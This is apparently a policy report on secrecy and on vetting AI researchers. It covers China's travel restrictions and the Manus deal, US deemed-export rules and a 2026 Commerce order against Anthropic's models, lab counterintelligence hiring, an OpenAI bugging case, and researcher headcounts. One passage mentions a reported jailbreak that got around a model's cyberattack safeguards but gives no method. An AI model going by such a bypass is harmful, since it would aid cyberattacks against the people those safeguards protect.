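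Isolation also made other countries slow to trust good Soviet work. In 1950, at Arzamas-16, Sakharov and Igor Tamm proposed the design that became the tokamak, now the leading type of experimental fusion reactor. Many Western scientists doubted the excellent tokamak results that Soviet researchers announced in 1968, until a British team brought its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them in 1969.

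### Outstanding work under secrecy

The tokamak is one of several major advances that came from weapons laboratories. Scientists at Los Alamos developed the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to solve problems too complicated to calculate directly, and researchers in almost every science now use it. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan of Los Alamos were the first to detect the neutrino, in 1956. Baker and Hamilton thought the laboratories had, on the whole, managed the tension between science and secrecy well for decades.

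Secrecy did not prevent excellent research at the weapons laboratories, but they had generous budgets, the best computers and exceptional people, so their record can't show that secrecy was harmless. Los Alamos also published the Monte Carlo method and the neutrino result openly. In 1999, its senior scientists warned that the laboratory would lose its vitality without strong ties to outside science (Wilhelmy 1999, *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

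Defenders claim that the controls delay rivals. If perfect security could have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, that might have justified a good deal of lost research and some unfairness to individuals. Applying the same controls to people whose work is not sensitive is much harder to justify. After the Lee case, the Energy Department extended strict rules even to laboratories that did no secret work. John Hamre, who led a commission on the results, argues in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the department should closely guard a few "islands" of secret work and leave the surrounding "ocean" of research open.

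Government advisers had reached a similar view decades earlier. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, a 1970 Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz thought the government could perhaps cut classified technical information by as much as 90 per cent. Its members even suspected that the United States might gain more than it lost by dropping secrecy altogether, but they did not think that was practical.

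## How does China restrict travel by AI specialists?

China has long limited foreign travel by its nuclear scientists, and it now applies similar limits to AI specialists at private companies. Some of these companies publish their models for anyone to download, so their staff's work is hardly secret. Anonymous sources told the news agency Bloomberg that selected founders, researchers and executives need official permission before they go abroad. The Soviet exit visa was a similar requirement, but it applied to everyone.

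The Chinese government has published a regulation on exit bans and a decision cancelling the sale of an AI company. Outsiders know about held passports, travel approvals and families only from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Most outlets that carried these stories were repeating Bloomberg, the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal or The Information, so the large number of articles adds little confirmation.

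### Warnings and held passports

On 28 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations, as they believed it had done when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at US request.

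Chinese officials discouraged executives in AI and robotics from visiting the United States or its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Americans with security clearances have similar duties, but they accept them in return for access to secrets.

Nover (2025) noted that there was still no official travel ban, only warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where the parent company of the AI developer DeepSeek has its headquarters.

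DeepSeek had become famous that January, when it released a model that competed with the best American ones. In March The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people said the Zhejiang government was screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, according to NDTV's summary of the same report.

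The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the order to hold passports came from DeepSeek's managers or from the state, or how many of its roughly 130 employees it affected. A company might hold passports to stop rivals from hiring its staff, even without pressure from officials. Either way, an employee without a passport can't leave the country, and an employer can impose this restriction overnight without a law or border guards.

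### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a system that independently carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 the start-up turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus on 29 December for about $2 billion.

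Meta said Manus would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that the start-up still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026). From their point of view, a team trained in China had moved to Singapore and joined an American company within half a year.

In March 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, were based in Singapore but went. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they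 could still travel within the country.

The commission announced on 27 April that it was prohibiting the foreign purchase of Manus and ordering the parties to undo it. Xinhua's official account, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gives no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the decision referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular legal entity, and infers that China will disregard a company's foreign registration if its founders, core technology or research came from China.

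Meta complied. On 11 August Manus told users that it would become independent again, and by September it was operating under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China.

China separated Manus from Meta, but Meta probably kept some of what it had learned. More than seven months passed between the purchase and Manus's announcement, and colleagues can share a lot of tacit knowledge in that time. The exit bans worked only because the founders came when officials asked them to. Other Chinese founders abroad now have a good reason to refuse such a request.

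The sale strengthened an existing policy, since the travel warnings and held passports came months earlier. In June 2026 the government also issued new rules on investment abroad. They extend to sending people to work in other countries and providing technical guidance and training across borders, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). A team that wanted to follow Manus to Singapore would face these rules even if its members were free to travel.

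### Permission for individuals

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by some AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) describes them as people who do advanced AI work and whom the state considers strategically important. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need approval.

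Officials add people to a list according to how important they judge each person to be to the country, not simply by seniority or employer, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), the full Bloomberg report as republished by the Indian news site ThePrint. The list includes founders, researchers and executives, but Bloomberg's sources did not know how far it would extend. The industry ministry and the two companies did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

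Choosing people by importance rather than rank makes sense if the aim is to keep tacit knowledge in the country, because a junior engineer may understand a training method better than a vice-president does. It also keeps the list short. But officials have to judge each person's value, as American officials did when deciding which Chinese scientists to hold in the 1950s, and people can't easily tell whether they are about to be added to the list.

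In late September Bloomberg reported that China had extended the controls to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for a short trip abroad, according to Wu (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, a Taiwanese summary of the report. The requirement was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg's sources did not say that it covered the relatives of everyone on the list. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, two of the sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, and the government planned to add more people over time.

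Wu reports speculation that the real purpose of restricting relatives is to prevent whole families from fleeing. That seems likely, because a specialist whose children must stay in China has a strong reason to return from a conference, so officials can approve more trips at less risk. The Soviet Union used families in much the same way, and China had already sometimes extended limits on nuclear scientists and heads of state firms to their relatives.

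### What the published regulation allows

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its regulation on exit and entry on 31 July 2026. The regulation is dated 22 July and took effect on 15 September. Much of it is unrelated to technology, including its provisions on safety warnings for tourists, foreigners who lie on visa applications, and agencies that arrange travel documents.

Article 4 lists three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table follows the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

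| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body verifies the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
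| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No term given |

The technology ground matters most for AI specialists. Suppose an engineer gives a foreign partner details of a controlled technology without a licence. If the commerce ministry found that this broke the export rules and might endanger technological security, it would tell the immigration authorities, who would stop the engineer at the border.

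Article 6 requires the ministry to tell the engineer in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and what remedies are available, though it does not itself create a right of appeal. The ministry can skip this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could cover most cases involving sensitive technology, and someone who doesn't know the reasons for a ban can hardly challenge it.

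The harshest part of the regulation is that it sets no time limit on travel restrictions for a Chinese engineer who breaks an export rule. Russian law, by contrast, restricts people who knew secrets for at most ten years after their last access to them.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how broadly Article 4 applies. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that it requires a violation, and that officials may not stop people solely because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks it gives a clear legal basis for bans like those on the Manus founders, even when nobody has broken an export rule. The text is closer to Song and Guan's reading, because it ties the ban to a breach of regulations. But it does not list all the regulations that count, so a breach of the investment rules might be enough.

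An AI engineer could also break the rules fairly easily. Song and Guan warn companies that using cloud storage, remote access or a portable device, or even having a conversation, might count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They advise companies to check core technical staff before each trip, set clear limits on what they may discuss and keep written records. Companies that follow this advice will do much of the monitoring for the state.

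The Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, has tried to reassure ordinary travellers by saying that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that officials can define security and criminal activities vaguely and adjust the definitions, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases.

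### Why the approvals are a separate system

It is doubtful that the regulation is the legal basis for restricting AI specialists, though several news reports treat it as such and Wu says it authorized the September extension to families. Article 4 applies to citizens who have done something wrong, but the people on Bloomberg's list need permission because they are valuable, and their families need it because they are related to them. The approvals had also begun months before the regulation took effect, and Song and Guan write that it creates no new system of exit approval.

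Another legal basis may be the exit and entry law that took effect in 2013, which lets State Council departments bar citizens who may endanger national security from leaving the country, even if they have committed no violation. Bloomberg's sources did not say that officials were relying on this law. Officials may not need it, because specialists who want to keep a career in China have good reason to obey an informal instruction.

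Someone under a formal ban should normally get a written decision naming an authority and giving reasons. The reports of individual approvals mention no published criteria, deadline for an answer or way to appeal. They also don't cover what happens to a person who goes to the airport without asking for approval. Song and Guan explain that when public officials ignore their employer's travel rules, it is generally an internal matter, and that border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it. If the same holds for AI specialists, a listed researcher who still has a passport could perhaps board a plane once, but not again.

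Unpublished approvals give the state more flexibility. Officials can let a researcher attend one conference and refuse the next, and they need not admit to foreign investors that a restriction exists. But the researcher cannot know what would persuade officials to approve a trip. Soviet applicants had the same problem when officials refused them because of secrets that nobody would specify.

### Effects so far

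There is very little good evidence about the controls' effects. The number of people on the list is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them travelled less, moved abroad or changed jobs.

The evidence on conferences and visits consists of two anecdotes from before the approvals began. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and another founder cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. Liang may have had other reasons to decline, since his company had just become the most talked-about in the industry.

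Bloomberg predicted that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. The reasoning is sound, because anyone who leaves before becoming important avoids the list. China could then lose some of its most promising young researchers while tightening its control over established ones. Bloomberg also warned that AI firms will find it harder to recruit and keep staff, but both claims are forecasts. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, said in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). Ma spoke before Bloomberg's report appeared, so the remark is a general view about retention, not evidence of the approvals' effects.

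The rule on unlawful acts abroad may also discourage people from coming back. The ban starts on the day a person returns to China, so anyone who fears one can avoid it by staying away. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) points out that embassies and provincial governments would judge a person's conduct abroad. A researcher who has worked for an American laboratory can't be sure how they would judge that work.

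The Manus case has made moving to Singapore look less safe for Chinese companies. Singapore had been popular with those that wanted to distance themselves from China. Founders who plan to sell to an American buyer now have a reason to start abroad, before they hire a team or build anything in China, but it is unknown whether many are doing so. Foreign companies are also worried, because the regulation covers their Chinese employees too, according to the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

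### Keeping an advantage

China restricts these people's travel so that they will keep developing AI in China. In February 2025, the month of the first reported travel warnings, President Xi Jinping met leading technology entrepreneurs and urged them to show their talent. Someone on the list can still train the largest model their company can afford, probably with the state's help.

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a foreign rival can study them without meeting its staff. But the rival would still lack the tacit knowledge of the people who trained the models, including which methods failed and how they fixed problems. The travel controls protect this knowledge and keep the researchers from working for someone else.

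Travel limits do not slow research inside the country, and might speed it up by keeping skilled people there. A government that wanted to halt the development of superintelligence could use the same lists and border checks to stop researchers from moving to a country that still allowed it, but would also have to control their research at home.

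## How do the United States and its AI companies vet AI staff?

The United States has no equivalent of China's list of AI specialists who need approval to travel, and no general rule requires the people who train the most capable models to hold a security clearance. A nuclear bomb design is secret by law from the start, even if a private physicist works it out alone, but no similar law covers AI research. Some AI staff need clearances because their company does secret work for the government. A company generally can't get clearances for its other staff.

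Each company therefore decides how closely to check its staff. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should take responsibility for security at the leading laboratories instead of leaving it to the companies. For now, the government's main legal power over who may see what inside these companies comes from export law.

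### The deemed-export rule

American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This is called a deemed export. A company may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these rules, before it can show a foreign employee a document that it freely shows to American employees.

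The rule depends on immigration status, not loyalty. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule therefore applies to an engineer from Beijing on a work visa only until she gets a green card. If she had settled permanently in Canada before coming to the US, the rule would treat her as Canadian.

The deemed-export rule also covers only technology on the government's export control list. The Biden administration planned to add model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration rescinded that plan in May 2025. Most people at an AI company can therefore do their jobs without a deemed-export licence.

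Export law is difficult to apply to AI models because they can produce controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel, who have studied how export law applies to AI, described this problem in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026). Suppose a foreign researcher tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a chemical weapon. If the model answers well, the answer may be controlled technology, and the company may have exported it by letting that researcher run the test.

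Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The company must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Companies can share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Separate rules for military technology are stricter, and officials' policy under them is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, so Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping some employees out of weapons-related tests.

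### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked with the deemed-export rule for decades. They comply through technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The bureau looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

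Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to adopt these plans with one large change. In other industries, companies log who opened which file. An AI model can generate controlled information on demand, so they argue that AI companies should log staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Such logs would deter misuse and give investigators evidence. They would also record much of a researcher's working day. Wartime censors at Los Alamos read residents' letters but had no comparable record of their work.

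The two authors would match the vetting to the harm a person could do.

| What the employee can reach | Vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | A check of immigration status and of government lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | A review of travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries |
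| Raw model weights, or the power to disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an adapted form of the government's guidelines for clearances |

The SL5 Task Force, which has drafted a security standard for AI companies, proposes a similar scale. These schemes focus on people who could copy the model, much as the Energy Department's closest checks fall on people who could take a weapon. A leading researcher who knows how to train the next model but cannot move the current model's weights might face only the middle check. This makes sense for protecting files, but it gives less protection to tacit knowledge, which the researcher could take to another employer without copying anything.

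### The letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department stretched the export rules on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the company's two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also had to bar its foreign staff from using the models, which some of them had helped to build.

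Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and do not seem to have suspected those employees of anything. Amazon had raised the concern, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the only technique it had seen was narrow and turned up minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

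The letter was issued under a power that lets the bureau tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau often uses this power to stop sales of chip technology to China, but had never used it against every foreign person regardless of country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

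The order's legal basis was doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into a model never sees its weights or source code. The bureau itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on many of another model's replies, a method called distillation. But the rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is hard to see why distillation should be treated more strictly. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

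This argument is stronger for customers than for staff. An employee who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, so the government would have a better case for a narrower order aimed only at foreign researchers inside the laboratories.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The outcome does not prevent the department from sending a similar letter to another company, and in his 26 June letter Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed.

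Other companies took it as a warning. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The Information reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, and that industry resistance kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

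This rule is meant to keep technology from foreigners, but applying it to every laboratory could inadvertently slow research considerably until companies replaced the affected researchers or obtained licences for them. A laboratory with 500 researchers on visas might have to file 500 applications and keep those people away from its best models in the meantime. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that this could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. That overstates the effect, since companies could apply for licences and the rule exempts permanent residents.

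### Federal help and California's limits

One week before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that treated the companies more as partners. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to do so. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not require any company to vet its staff, and it leaves open what help with vetting would involve.

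Companies have good reason to want the government's help with vetting. An employer can check an applicant's degree and criminal record, but it usually has no way to know whether the applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, while the FBI might know.

Most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters in California, where state law makes it harder for companies to investigate such things themselves. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that orders a background report from an outside investigator to tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence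 assessment.

The law allows background checks but forbids secret ones of this kind. This is a sensible protection for ordinary jobs, since reports contain mistakes and the subject is often best able to spot them. It works badly when a spy could learn from the report what investigators know.

Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. They would also let Congress override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs. Their plan would probably catch some people a company would miss, but the company would have to rely on a judgement it could not examine, as Groves did when he accepted the British assurance about Fuchs. Unless Congress required it, an AI engineer who lost access on such a recommendation might not get the written reasons or the chance of a hearing that a weapons designer with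 a Q clearance gets.

The White House also announced an accord with the AI industry in late September 2026. It is not clear whether the accord will lead to standards for vetting staff.

### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

Meanwhile, the companies have been building their own security services. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Jason Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, takes the figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce, via Reuters. The hiring counts depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, but the rise is too steep for that to explain much of it.

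Some of the recruits had been senior officials. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. OpenAI's board also includes a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Financial Times based its account of these arrangements on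 unnamed people familiar with each company's plans.

In the filing it made before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined. An identity check at hiring deals with false identities, but only continuing attention to staff can deal with later pressure, which is presumably why the companies want people who have done this work for a government.

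Executives are also at risk. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive lost his position after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think the company lost secrets. Unlike someone with a clearance, the head of a private company has no duty to report such a relationship unless the company imposes one, and its security staff may hesitate to question their boss.

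### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that an engineer who had worked there since July 2025 had planted it about two days earlier, and called the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and he first appeared in court on 13 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

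The room had no security camera when the device was placed there, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room on several dates. He had no authority to attend meetings there. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. The company also said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices around the building.

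Prosecutors argued that he was about to flee. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, his country of citizenship, for 12 October. The day after his arrest, his wife and baby left on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official arranged. The defence answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the device was allegedly planted, and that he meant to spend his paternity leave at home. His lawyers also said that the official was his wife's brother-in-law. A judge refused to release him.

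He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

Whatever the court decides, the case gives little support for rules based on nationality. The engineer's lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and was due for a citizenship interview the following month (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). He had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the deemed-export rule would have applied to him as it does to a US citizen, and so would the June letter. If the allegations are true, a background check at hiring did not stop him either.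 Somebody noticed the device, and OpenAI identified a suspect from what he had done inside the building.

### Whether to exclude people by nationality

Some officials want to exclude whole groups. The three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons already ban nationals of adversary countries. At a Senate hearing in February 2025, Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary at the Energy Department, proposed that the Senate consider extending the ban to all 17 of the department's laboratories, some of which do AI research. He said that Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories had stolen inventions, and that Chinese law requires every citizen to give the state information on request. The hearing record is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025).

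The legal obligation is the better of his two arguments, because an honest researcher with parents in Shanghai may find it hard to refuse a request from the Chinese state, and vetting in California cannot change that. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, told the same hearing that China collects technology through scientists, students and business people, while American defences are designed to stop professional spies. But she also insisted on protecting the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity, and did not present exclusion as the only remedy. Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that the Manhattan Project had relied on Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from countries at war with the United States.

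A ban would also miss many spies. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, three were born in the United States.

A ban on foreign staff would harm an AI company far more than a weapons laboratory, which already hires mainly citizens for secret work. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so a ban would remove far fewer than 70 per cent. But 38 per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, and China is recruiting hard to bring such people back. The studies of the China Initiative suggest that suspicion alone can drive some of them away.

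For these reasons, Khawam and Schnabel would base access on a person's conduct and contacts, and refuse it by nationality only where the law already requires that. That seems right for private companies, provided that the government supplies the vetting help it has offered. Without that help, a company has little to judge a person by except their nationality and what it can observe at work.

Others want controls on everyone, including citizens. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers called for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*). Without a new law, the government could grant deemed-export licences only for foreign staff who pass a background check. To require the same check for American employees, it would probably need either legislation or the companies' agreement.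 The checks would also need to be faster than recent Top Secret investigations, which have taken about five months, because companies competing for researchers can't easily leave new hires idle that long.

All of these measures, from the logs to the proposed clearances, are meant to stop people from stealing AI technology or passing it to a foreign state. They do not limit what the company itself may build, so a researcher who had passed every check could still work on superintelligence.

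## Could watching researchers enforce a ban on AI research?

A government that banned research toward superintelligence would need to know who could do that research and what they were working on. It would learn little of this from company vetting. The difficulty of finding this out depends first on who counts as an AI researcher, and estimates range from a few hundred people to tens of millions.

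### How many people there are

In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 names on the contributor lists that OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish alongside their models. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues rounded up.

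That estimate dates from November 2025 and is probably too low by now. DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in one year, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The group that matters most may be much smaller. At DeepSeek, a core of 31 people appear on all seven papers Hoover studied. In 2025 David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

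Wider definitions include far more people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data on people who have published AI research, released models or produced similar work. Its figures for 21 countries in 2025 add up to about 523,000 people, including 220,520 in the United States. The data leave out China.

| Who counts | Approximate number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Scher and colleagues |
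| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | Scher and colleagues |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Scher and colleagues |
| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | 523,000 | Stanford HAI |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Scher and colleagues |
| Professional software developers | 47 million | Scher and colleagues |

Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people whose work could matter to frontier AI (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, June 2026).

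### Where they come from and where they work

China probably has more AI researchers than any other country. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Stanford HAI describes the United States as home to the most AI talent, but its data leave out China.

AI research has shifted quickly from the United States towards China. In samples of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the share working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). At another global AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong produced more than half of the papers and the United States about 32 per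 cent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Counts of papers and authors aren't strictly comparable, but the direction is clear.

Nationality is a poor guide to where someone works. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions in that year. Six years later 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Almost half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace had spent time at an institution outside China.

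According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The population also changes fast because many researchers are young. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* says that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, so a register of researchers would go out of date within a few years unless officials kept adding graduates.

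### Headcount, jurisdiction and definition

The United States already vets far more people than a narrow ban would cover. About 5.5 million people were eligible for access to secrets in early fiscal year 2026, and 2.2 to 2.4 million of them were in jobs that used that access, according to Pentagon figures reported by ClearanceJobs. The 5.5 million figure is higher than the official count of 3.7 million for 2023, so the two sources do not seem to count the same people. Adding 30,000 AI researchers to the 2.2 to 2.4 million people in jobs that use their access would increase that group by little more than 1 per cent.

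Delay would again be the bigger problem. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects an average of 146 days to finish a high-risk case, the category that includes Top Secret clearances, against a target of 75. Applicants from industry wait longer, at 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Officials take more than half of that time (126 days, according to ClearanceJobs) to make a decision after the investigation ends.

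The main investigating agency had 121,000 cases pending according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report, and more than 152,000 according to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). If 30,000 AI researchers applied at once, the queue would grow by a fifth to a quarter. That would be a nuisance, but a government that cared about superintelligence could hire more investigators.

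Officials also use clearances for a different purpose, which is to predict whether someone who has asked for access will keep secrets. To enforce a ban, they would have to keep finding out what people are doing for as long as the ban lasted. That would include people who have asked the government for nothing and may want to avoid it.

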